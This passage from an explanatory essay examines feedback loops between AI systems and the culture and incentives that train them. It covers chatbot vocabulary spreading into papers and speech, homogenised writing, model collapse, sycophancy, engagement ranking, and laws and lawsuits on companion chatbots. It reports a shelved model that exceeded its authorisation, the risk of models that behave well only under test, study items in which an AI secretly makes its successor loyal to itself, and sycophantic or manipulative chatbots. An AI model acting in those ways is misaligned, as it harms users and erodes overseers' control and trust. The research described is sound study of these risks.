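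OpenAI's decision in September is better evidence for domestication. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up a launch in a fiercely competitive market because the model was not obedient enough, which is the sort of choice Boudry and Friederich expect.

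The same decision shows that OpenAI's training had produced a model that overstepped its limits, so its earlier stages had been selecting for something other than staying within them. If the company changes the training so that overstepping is no longer rewarded, the next model may be more obedient. If it mainly keeps adjusting models until one passes the test, it may end up selecting for models that behave well during tests, as Lo and Zhao's analysis of strong penalties suggests.

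Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for the industry to slow down together. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Sam Altman agreed and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

Such calls partly support Hendrycks, since companies that could slow down alone without any disadvantage wouldn't need an agreement. They also show foresight, which blind selection lacks. Unlike bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics, competitors who see where a race is heading can try to change its rules.

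Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. So far, Anthropic has committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman has pledged that OpenAI will do the same. This is the easier part, because evaluators only take up some staff time and reduce secrecy somewhat, whereas a slower pace could lose a company customers if a rival doesn't slow down too. A stronger test of the domestication argument would be whether a company delays a profitable model while a competitor is selling a similar one, and then delays the next one as well.

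## How AI changes the culture that trains it

Developers decide which models to release, but they have much less control over the published writing that later models learn from. If people have picked up a chatbot's habits, even filtering out all machine-written text would not remove the chatbot's influence from the training data.

### Words that spread through scientific papers

Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve", which let researchers track its influence. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) counted words in 14.4 million biomedical abstracts from PubMed, published between 2010 and mid-2024. They extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict how many abstracts would contain it in 2024. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted.

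The Covid pandemic also changed scientists' vocabulary quickly, but mostly by adding words for new subjects, such as "remdesivir". Nearly all the words that surged in 2024 were style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs, such as "showcasing". A new research topic is unlikely to explain that change.

"Potential" appeared in 4.5 percentage points more abstracts than expected, so language models had probably edited at least that share. Combining 222 rarer words raised this minimum to 11 per cent, and a separate group of ten common words gave almost the same figure. The minimum was 4 per cent or less for the United Kingdom, but 38 per cent for computational papers from China. But native English speakers may use chatbots just as much and be better at deleting words that sound unnatural.

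Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, improved on this method. If a fraction p of abstracts would have contained a word anyway, and a fraction q actually do, the share that a model has edited is at least

(q − p) / (1 − p)

because a model can add the word only to abstracts that would have lacked it. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50 per cent of abstracts, compared with an expected 33 per cent, so models had edited at least 25 per cent. By combining many words and searching full papers, the researchers estimated that 89 per cent of papers that month had signs of a model's involvement. This doesn't mean that models wrote most of the text. In passages of 255 words, the figure was 68 per cent for Discussion sections and 32 per cent for Methods.

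For all of 2025, the estimate was 72 per cent for countries where most people aren't native English speakers, and 37 per cent for the rest. Papers from the first group used to contain far fewer of these words than papers from the second, but by 2025 they contained almost as many. Part of this loss of variety may therefore benefit scientists whose English used to hold them back.

Both studies assume that people's own vocabulary would have kept following its earlier trend. If scientists started using "delve" because they had read it in other papers, the method would count them as AI users. Holzwarth and colleagues expect this effect to be small, and their expectation is supported by surveys in which most researchers admit to using AI for writing. But to find out whether people pick up a chatbot's words, researchers had to look beyond written text.

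### From writing into speech

*The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that words typical of language models had become more common in machine-learning conference talks as well as in papers. But speakers often prepare their talks in writing, perhaps with a chatbot's help. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) therefore examined podcasts, using software to select 824,634 episodes of unscripted conversation.

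For each word that ChatGPT favours, the team built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT doesn't favour and whose use had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The control gives an estimate of how common the word would have been without ChatGPT. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44 per cent higher than this estimate. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their controls, though the rise was statistically clear for only 13. The researchers also repeated the analysis using various earlier dates as the release date, and found no comparable rise.

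Use of "delve" has since fallen. By early 2026 it was 15 per cent below the estimate in science and technology podcasts, and 35 per cent below in a sample from all categories. The fall began around the time that OpenAI changed its free model and "delve" became widely known as a sign of AI writing. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention and stayed more common. People can apparently resist a habit once they recognise its source, which suggests that the habits nobody talks about will last longest.

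Other events could have affected the podcasts, so the clearest evidence of causation comes from the team's experiment with 496 people. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud, using the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 participants noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

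The experiment can't show whether the effect lasts for more than a few minutes. People also copy each other's words to a similar extent, but friends copy from many different people, whereas hundreds of millions of people talk to a handful of chatbots.

### Better stories that resemble each other

Shared vocabulary would matter less if people's ideas still differed. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for young readers. They randomly assigned participants to work alone, with the option of asking GPT-4 for one opening idea, or with the option of asking for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

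Stories by people who could request five ideas from an AI scored 8.1 per cent higher for novelty than stories by people working alone, and 9.0 per cent higher for usefulness, a measure of how suitable and publishable they were. The writers who scored lowest on a separate creativity test gained the most, and those who scored highest gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser used software that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its content, and measured how close each story was to the average of the others in its group. On a 100-point scale, access to AI ideas raised similarity by 0.9 points with one idea and 0.7 with up to five. These increases are roughly a tenth of the 8.1-point range among stories written without AI. Because access was assigned at random, the experiment shows that access caused both the better ratings and the greater similarity.

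The measure has weaknesses. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) argues that it is sensitive to text length. The stories in Doshi and Hauser's study all had eight sentences, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because sentences vary in length.

Similar patterns appear outside fiction. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research in which essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a study of 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyse their games. They played better, but their opening moves became more alike. Chess has a clear measure of success, which stories lack, so some of that convergence may have come from players finding stronger openings.

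AI suggestions can also make writing from different cultures converge on the style of one of them. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 118 people from India and the United States write about topics from their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles, and saved the Americans more effort than the Indians.

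AI can also move people's writing toward styles that aren't Western. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), each participant wrote one workplace email alone, one from an AI draft that spelled everything out, and one from a draft that left more to shared understanding. According to the title, the drafts changed people's styles. A company that offers everyone the same kind of draft is therefore making a cultural choice, even if it only meant to save people time.

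Most of this research covers single sessions or limited samples, as *Technohybridism* (2026) points out. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) adds that earlier studies tested only a few fixed set-ups, so they don't show which designs would preserve variety. An assistant designed to give each writer a different kind of idea might reduce the variety of a collection of stories less, or even increase it.

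### What reaches the web

Much of this writing ends up online, where developers collect it. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used AI-detection software to check 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They corrected for the software's error rates, partly by running it on pages from before 2022. They estimated that about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had been growing by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025, nearly twice as fast as in the two years before.

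AI text was most common on sites that few important sites link to, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. It appeared on about 27 per cent of pages on these sites, compared with about 12 per cent on the best-connected sites. A developer that favours well-known sources will therefore collect less AI text than the overall figure suggests, but will also miss much of what ordinary people write.

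### How rare things disappear

In a hypothetical example, a model learns exactly how common each dish is in a collection of 100 recipes, then writes 100 new recipes at random in those proportions. The next model trains only on the new recipes. The table shows the chance that a dish will be missing from them.

| Dish | Recipes out of 100 | Chance that the next 100 include none |
|---|---|---|
| Lasagne | 10 | 0.003% |
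| Dumplings | 5 | 0.6% |
| Rhubarb soup | 2 | 13% |
| Seaweed pudding | 1 | 37% |

If seaweed pudding drops out of the training data, no later model can bring it back, because none of them will have been trained on it. There is a more than 80 per cent chance that it will have disappeared after ten rounds. The common dishes also become more or less common by chance, and in the end only one will remain, though this would usually take far longer. Larger samples protect seaweed pudding, but a model that writes a million recipes will still often miss a dish that makes up one in a million.

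*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of sampling argument to explain model collapse. Real models also make errors because they can't represent the data perfectly and their training is imperfect. The team trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next version on that dataset, and repeated the process.

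Later versions still learned part of the task, but predicted real text less well. They produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some strange text that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. Keeping a random 10 per cent of the original data in each round kept the damage minor.

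### Keeping the original data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object that developers don't normally throw away old data each time they train a model. In the recipe example, a developer who added the new recipes to the old ones would always have at least one for seaweed pudding. If the first model left it out, its share might fall to half a per cent, but it could still reappear in later batches.

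Researchers trained successive generations of language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on simple children's stories. When each generation's output replaced the previous data, the models got steadily worse at predicting the original stories. When the output was added to all the earlier data, they stayed as good or improved slightly. Models still got worse when a growing amount of purely generated text replaced the originals, so having more data doesn't fully explain the difference.

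For a simple linear model, the researchers also proved that keeping the data limits the damage. If each generation replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. If the data accumulate, each generation makes up a smaller share of the total, and the error stays below

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times its original size, however many generations there are.

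Keeping the original data when adding model outputs can prevent collapse, but models may still lose quality and detail. In a test with pictures of faces, error rose slowly even with the original data, and later models stopped producing details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can still end up worse than one trained on real data alone. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions, but constructs cases where those assumptions fail and collapse happens quickly.

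Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several definitions, including any increase in error and the loss of rare data. The faces without glasses would count as collapse under either definition, but not if the term means an error that keeps growing without limit.

Old data can't solve the problem permanently, either. A collection that ends in 2021 is free of ChatGPT's influence but contains nothing about later events, so developers need new human writing too. Yakura and colleagues argue that such writing no longer gives models a reference point independent of AI, because people have started to adopt habits from AI.

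### Publishing as a form of training

People also choose which AI output to publish. Midjourney, an image generator, shows a user four pictures for each request, and the user can pick one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a dataset of generated images, includes only the pictures that users enlarged. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) showed that training a model on the outputs people choose makes it produce more of what they like, even if nobody trains a reward model.

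Suppose half of a model's pictures are sunny and half gloomy. Users see two at a time and publish one, and when the two differ they choose the sunny one 60 per cent of the time. If s is the share of sunny pictures, the share among published pictures is

s + 0.2 × s(1 − s)

If each new model trains only on published pictures, the sunny share rises to 55 per cent after one round and 89 per cent after ten. A mild preference leaves few gloomy pictures, although users choose them fairly often when they have the option.

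Ferbach and colleagues found that when users choose from a very large number of options, training on their choices for t rounds has exactly the same effect as RLHF with a penalty of λ = 1/t for departing from the original model. Ten rounds correspond to λ = 0.1, which was enough to turn a slight preference for agreeable answers into a strong tendency in the earlier RLHF example. The same could happen to text if people post the chatbot answers that flatter them and delete the rest.

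Real data help here too. If half of each training set were real photographs, split equally between sunny and gloomy, the sunny share would settle at about 55 per cent. The researchers tested this with a model that generates small images of ten kinds of things, using image-recognition software in place of human users. When the software favoured planes, the model eventually produced almost nothing else. When it favoured any image it could identify with confidence, some kinds still crowded out others, although nobody had chosen them. Mixing in real images kept the ten kinds roughly balanced, and the average score still rose.

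The people who do the choosing determine whose taste counts. Ferbach and colleagues point out that the people who rated images for one widely used dataset were mostly Western and well educated. Someone might also choose badly on purpose, for instance to damage a rival's model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that adding a limited amount of real data does not prevent the damage.

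Ferbach and colleagues assume that people's preferences stay the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets them change along with the model, and finds that preferences can drift and variety can disappear. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people took on an AI system's bias, which gives this worry some experimental support.

### What models learn from writing about AI

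The web is also full of opinions about how AI behaves, from science fiction to posts by users who wanted GPT-4o back. A model trained on thousands of stories about treacherous AI might learn that AI assistants act this way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varying only the training text about AI.

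The models then answered questions with two options, one of which was misaligned, meaning it served the AI's own power or survival at the expense of what people wanted. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the current AI. The team had used AI to generate training documents about the situations in one set of questions but not in a second set.

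| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra text on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the better test because the extra documents nearly gave away the answers to the first set of questions. Its results support the idea that ordinary writing about AI makes models behave somewhat worse, and that stories about well-behaved AI make them behave much better. Extra stories about badly behaved AI made no difference in that column.

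All four models then received the same further training to make them safe and helpful chatbots. When the researchers also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned option 34 per cent of the time in the first set, compared with 9 per cent for the one that had read about well-behaved AI. The model that had read extra stories about bad AI also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because later training can more easily correct a behaviour the model has already learned to recognise.

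The experiment tested small models choosing between written options, which is weak evidence of how a large one would act with real power. But it suggests that developers can counteract this part of the loop by adding a modest amount of their own text to the training data, even if people keep writing gloomy novels about AI.

### Beliefs that stop changing

If people learn from a chatbot that has learned from people, they may mistake an echo of their own opinions for new evidence. Qiu and colleagues' *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines lock-in as a belief becoming entrenched beyond recovery, and models when a group might reach that point. In the model, N agents try to estimate some quantity, λ₁ and λ₂ measure how much humans and AI trust each other, and the threshold is

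(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1

In simulations, the group's beliefs approached the truth when the product was 0.9, but settled on a false value in all 15 runs when it was 1.1. The product works a bit like the volume of a microphone near its own loudspeaker. Above a certain level, the echo builds on itself instead of dying away.

A group of 101 agents reaches the threshold when both trust levels are 0.1, and a group of 10,001 reaches it when both are only 0.01. Such low thresholds are more likely a sign that the model leaves out much of what keeps real beliefs in check, such as newspapers, experiments and arguments with people who use a different chatbot, than a sign that very slight trust could mislead a whole country. The simulations show how an echo can outweigh the evidence, but not how close any real society is to the threshold. Qiu and colleagues suggest watching for a loss of variety in a group's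 ideas as a sign of lock-in. Doshi and Hauser's stories would fit that description, though stories can become more alike without anyone's beliefs becoming harder to change.

### If culture needs people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could gradually lose their influence over society even if no AI system tried to seize power. Part of the argument is that culture has always depended on people. A song has to appeal to someone who will sing it, and a custom that ruins everyone who follows it will tend to die out. As AI produces and consumes more of culture, culture needs human participation less, so ideas and styles could spread without appealing to people or benefiting them. Product descriptions that AI writes for AI shopping agents could be an early case, since they don't have to appeal to human readers.

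*Memetic Capture* (2026) adds that people might not experience such a change as a loss, because culture shapes the preferences by which they judge it. Someone who grew up on chatbots' prose might find older novels badly written. This is a reasonable worry, but people do notice some changes and reverse them, as they did when they stopped saying "delve". Researchers can also detect changes that people don't feel, as Yakura and colleagues did by comparing speech with an estimate of what it would have been without ChatGPT.

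One objection is that the argument requires AI to take over the audience as well as the writing. The evidence so far is mostly about writing, and a page that nobody reads can add to the AI text online without influencing culture much. People also often care who made something. A fan who queues for a singer's autograph wants more than the sound of the song, so a machine that produced the same sound would not necessarily replace the singer.

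*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will progress without interruption. If progress stalled, or governments and companies held it back, people might keep many of the roles that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose. But some of the effects described above don't depend on further progress, since GPT-4 already made stories more alike.

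People may also lose influence while still taking part. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. Such teams could win most of the market by working faster, even if their output reflects human values less well. A novelist who lets a chatbot choose her plots because those books sell better would still have her name on the cover, so a count of human authors would miss her loss of influence.

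## Changing what the environment rewards

Every feedback loop in AI depends on some measure of success, so a developer who changes the measure also changes later systems. Developers can also limit what a product does, and lawmakers, courts and customers can make some ways of winning users less profitable.

### Measuring something other than clicks

In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected what platforms have learned about alternatives to ranking by predicted engagement, drawing on a workshop of 18 people from industry and research. Any replacement has to compete with engagement ranking, which they acknowledge does keep people coming back. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent over the next three months fell by an average of 20 per cent on Facebook and 10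 per cent on Instagram.

One alternative is a quality score, which a platform gives a post regardless of who is looking at it. The score may come from paid raters, a trained model or a simple rule. Facebook once removed many of its quality signals for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts than everyone else, but after two years they were less active. YouTube, by contrast, demoted videos it considered trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above that of a comparison group.

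Companies typically test a change for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. After a test that short, Facebook would probably have dropped its quality signals, and YouTube would probably have kept promoting trashy videos. A longer test was enough to show each company that better content was in its own interest. These may be unusually favourable examples, though, since outsiders know only about the experiments that companies have described or employees have leaked.

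Platforms can also survey people about particular posts, for example by asking whether a post was worth their time. Few people see these surveys, so platforms train models to predict everyone else's answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they used such surveys. One reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain about 4 per cent of the variation. Even weak predictions can help. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent.

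Surveys can fail because their results depend heavily on wording. People rarely give ratings below 4 out of 5, and they may like a post they don't consider good for the world. A company can also pick the question that produces the answer it wants. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose "good for the world" because the answers agreed with its existing measures of misinformation.

Later studies confirm that what people ask for differs from what they click on. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that feeds young adults arranged for themselves were less like an engagement-maximising feed than randomly ordered feeds were. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), researchers interviewed people about what they wanted to see and built feeds from the answers. Participants preferred these feeds 48 per cent of the time and the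 ordinary one 29 per cent of the time, so asking helped but did not always produce a feed they preferred.

Hardly any ranking change has had a detectable effect on well-being. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those with its new "meaningful social interactions" ranking and those who had gone without it for six months. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being either. Feeds may matter less to people's happiness than critics assume, or they may harm only a few people, such as someone with an eating disorder whose feed is full of diet videos. One platform at the workshop advised choosing narrow goals, because it is easier to protect teenagers from unwanted messages than to make them happier in general.

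### Waiting for the outcome

A chatbot's advice may take months to prove good or bad. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but the return visits it tracks are a poor measure of how the advice turned out. According to The Decoder, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o was favoured in A/B tests because users returned more often.

Suppose 100 people like the man with the food truck consult assistant A, which encourages them, and another 100 consult assistant B, which asks about permits and repairs. Each person rates the advice out of 5 the next day and again three months later.

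| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating the next day | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Bought a truck and are doing well (later rating 5) | 20 | 15 |
| Bought a truck and regret it (later rating 2) | 40 | 10 |
| Didn't buy one (later rating 4) | 40 | 75 |
| Average rating after three months | 3.40 | 3.95 |

A developer who trained on next-day ratings would make B more like A, and one who waited three months would do the opposite.

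The later ratings also have problems. A comes out ahead again if fewer than about one in seven of the people with regrets answer the second survey while everyone else does. The ratings also don't capture missed opportunities. Five more people succeeded with A than with B, and the people B talked out of a good business will never know what they missed, so training on later ratings may make an assistant too cautious. The delay is another problem, because GPT-5.1 spent only about four months in ChatGPT, which would have left little time to act on a three-month rating.

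*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated outcomes instead of waiting for them. A language model played a shopper who couldn't see the products' features and had to ask an assistant about them. After the simulated shopper made a decision, she learned whether the product met her needs, and only then rated the conversation. The team trained one assistant on these ratings and another on ratings given before the outcome was known, then had 200 real people try one or the other.

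| Ratings used in training | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Actual benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The benefit is −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for the cheapest suitable product, with lower scores for more expensive suitable products. People were similarly satisfied with the assistants at first, but one assistant led far more people to a purchase they regretted.

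Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate to remove the reward for deception, because the assistant can't improve a simulated outcome by describing a product more favourably. That is a real advantage, but an inaccurate simulation could still teach the assistant to give bad advice. Shopping is also an easy case, since a television either has the required resolution or doesn't. The participants learned the outcome within minutes and never had to use the television. If someone asked whether to leave her husband, the simulated outcome would be little more than a guess.

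Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) discuss personal advice of this kind in *Position*. They want every provider of language models to offer at least one opt-in mode optimised for users' long-term well-being. The user would pick a role for the assistant: a concierge that does what she asks, a collaborator that thinks with her, or a coach that challenges her. If the assistant disagreed, it would briefly say why, and she could overrule it.

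They describe three kinds of training signal. The cheapest is to score each reply for qualities that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. The most expensive is to compare whole conversations by how things turned out weeks later. The third falls between these in cost. A developer could train a model to forecast the outcome from the conversation so far, and reward each reply by how much it changes the forecast. If a reply raises the forecast rating from 3.0 to 3.4, it earns 0.4. Over a whole conversation, these rewards add up to the last forecast minus the first, so the chatbot gains nothing by simply prolonging the conversation. It could still gain from replies that raise the forecast without improving the outcome.

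Anderson and colleagues have not tested such a mode. The history of settings on social media suggests that few people would turn it on.

### Limits built into the product

In August 2025 OpenAI added reminders to ChatGPT that suggest taking a break during long sessions. Users can dismiss them with one click on a button labeled "Keep chatting". The announcement included no figures on how many users stopped, and the reminders don't change what the company earns from a long session or what the model learned in training.

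Defaults seem to matter more than reminders. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 internal Meta document, made public through a Massachusetts lawsuit, about an option to hide the number of likes on a post. When people had to turn the option on, 0.72 per cent did, compared with 35 per cent who left it on when it was the default. Hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison on Instagram by 2 per cent but had no effect on general well-being.

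Age limits are a stronger measure, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. But a company has to know who is under 18. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI was preparing a system to predict users' ages and apply suitable settings automatically. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 users are minors, and such a system identifies 90 per cent of them but mistakes 5 per cent of adults for minors. It would restrict 45 minors and about 48 adults, and miss 5 minors. Adults could prove their age with an identity document, but they would give up some privacy.

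Limits on chatbots' romantic behavior address a feedback loop within the conversation. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* cites an analysis of more than 391,000 messages from users who had come to harm. The analysis found that chatbots were 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest after the user had done so. A chatbot that didn't reciprocate would interrupt this pattern. But when Replika changed its policy, some users mourned the companion they had known, so a limit may do less harm if it applies before an attachment forms.

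Anderson and colleagues suggest watching long conversations for signs such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep or growing certainty based on weak evidence. The assistant could then slow down, say what it had noticed and encourage the user to talk to someone. To do this well, a company would have to monitor intimate conversations closely, and a false alarm could offend a user who was merely enthusiastic.

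Companies can also undo limits that drive users away. Gizmodo, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI executives declared a "code orange" in October 2025. They said the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, and set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Around the same time, the company announced it would relax some restrictions and allow chatbots more personality. The timing doesn't prove that the code orange led to this decision, but the episode shows why critics don't want to leave such limits to the companies.

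### Laws and lawsuits

Governments have started to act on several parts of the loop.

| Measure | What it requires | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| China's rules on human-like AI services, in force July 2026 | Providers may not foster dependence or offer minors virtual partners, and must let users leave easily | The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies, through fines of up to 200,000 yuan or orders to stop the service |
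| California's companion-chatbot law, in force January 2026 | Operators must disclose that a chatbot is AI if users could be misled, have a plan for suicidal users, and remind known minors every three hours to take a break | Injured users, who can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| EU ban on manipulative AI, in force February 2025 | Nobody may use manipulative or deceptive AI techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm | National authorities, through fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover |
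| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry, opened September 2025 | Seven companies must explain how they make money from engagement and test companion chatbots for harm | The commission, which can compel answers, though the inquiry itself imposes no penalties |

China's rules reach furthest into the feedback loop. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that they ban "excessively catering to users", which covers at least some sycophancy. Services must stop promptly when a user asks to leave, so the attempts to keep users from leaving that De Freitas and colleagues found on companion apps would break the rules. After every two hours of continuous use, services must send a reminder to users who show signs of dependence. Providers also need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from conversations,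 which removes some of the data that lets chatbots learn from users' weaknesses.

The rules don't define how much catering is excessive. The largest fine is only about $30,000, so the power to close a service matters much more. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the government's December 2025 draft left unclear whether the rules would cover only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final version excludes customer service, work assistants and services that answer factual questions, unless they involve ongoing emotional interaction. It may therefore be unclear whether the rules cover a work assistant that someone confides in every evening.

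Early signs suggest that the rules have changed what companies offer. In July the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents. It is unknown whether users are better off. The rules also prohibit content that violates "socialist core values", so providers have to please the government as well as protect their users.

California was the first American state to pass a law of this kind, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Like most such rules, it depends heavily on disclosure, but Help Net Security points out that some people still perceive a chatbot as human after being told plainly that it is a machine. Warnings about sycophancy also helped only partly in Chandra and colleagues' model. The right to sue may be the stronger part of the law, because it makes harm expensive even when no engagement measure records it.

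The EU's ban can apply to a technique that distorts people's decisions even if that wasn't the aim. But an authority has to show that the technique seriously impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. Showing this is feasible if a chatbot lies to sell a product, but much harder if the harm builds up over months of agreeable replies that are each innocuous.

Courts have so far dealt with social media more than with chatbots. In 2022 a British coroner ruled that content about self-harm and suicide on Instagram and Pinterest had contributed to the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell, and found that algorithms had sent her material she hadn't requested. An inquest can't award damages. In the United States, a law called Section 230 largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so recent claims have focused on the design of the apps. In March 2026 a Los Angeles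 jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children. The companies disputed the verdicts.

The best-known lawsuit over a chatbot ended without a verdict. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the app's characters, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the case and said she wasn't prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. A settlement sets no precedent, so it remains uncertain how far American law makes developers responsible for a chatbot's output.

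Six million dollars is trivial for companies the size of Meta and Google, but many similar claims were pending. Lawsuits also make evidence public, giving researchers and regulators measurements that companies would otherwise keep private, such as Meta's figures on hidden likes.

### Switching, audits and procurement

Users can discipline a company only if they can leave it. Someone whose assistant has learned about her family, work and health loses that accumulated knowledge when she switches to another. A right to take her data with her would make switching easier, and China's rules go part of the way by requiring providers to let users copy their chat histories.

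Easier switching increases the effect of people's existing preferences on which assistants gain users. Suppose a blunt assistant and a flattering one have 1,000 users each. Every month, 150 users of the blunt assistant and 100 users of the flattering one want to switch to the other, but the inconvenience stops half of each group. The flattering assistant gains 25 users a month. If switching becomes effortless, it gains 50. Easier switching therefore helps most where people can judge quality for themselves or have reliable information about it.

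Independent audits could supply some of that information. Anderson and colleagues want providers to state what each mode optimises for, and to repeat the same tests after every major update to see whether a chatbot has become more inclined to agree. Help Net Security adds that most safety tests examine one answer at a time and so miss harm that accumulates. An auditor would therefore need to test long conversations, and also need the company's records to learn which signals it used in training.

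The EU's Digital Services Act already makes the largest platforms pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient, and a company that knows the test can train its model to pass it. Keeping some test conversations secret and changing them regularly would make it harder to train for the test.

Large customers can demand such evidence without waiting for a law. Businesses provide over 40% of OpenAI's revenue, so a group of hospitals or universities could refuse to buy a model without published results on sycophancy, or tie part of the price to how users fare three months later. The standards buyers set also reflect their own priorities. A July 2025 executive order tells American federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. In principle, this should count against models that endorse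 whatever their users believe, but officials decide what counts as neutral, so developers may learn to please those officials instead.

### Choice, proxies and displacement

People might reasonably resent a company or government that decides what is good for them. An adult who enjoys a flattering companion may know exactly what it is. Anderson and colleagues accept this, which is why their mode is optional. But in the feed studies, people chose differently when they had time to think about what they wanted, and a ranking based on clicks also overrides those choices. Since so few people change settings, a company could ask every new user once which role she wants the assistant to play, with none preselected. The argument for leaving the choice to users is weaker for children, and for decisions that can hurt someone else, such as the sister in a quarrel.

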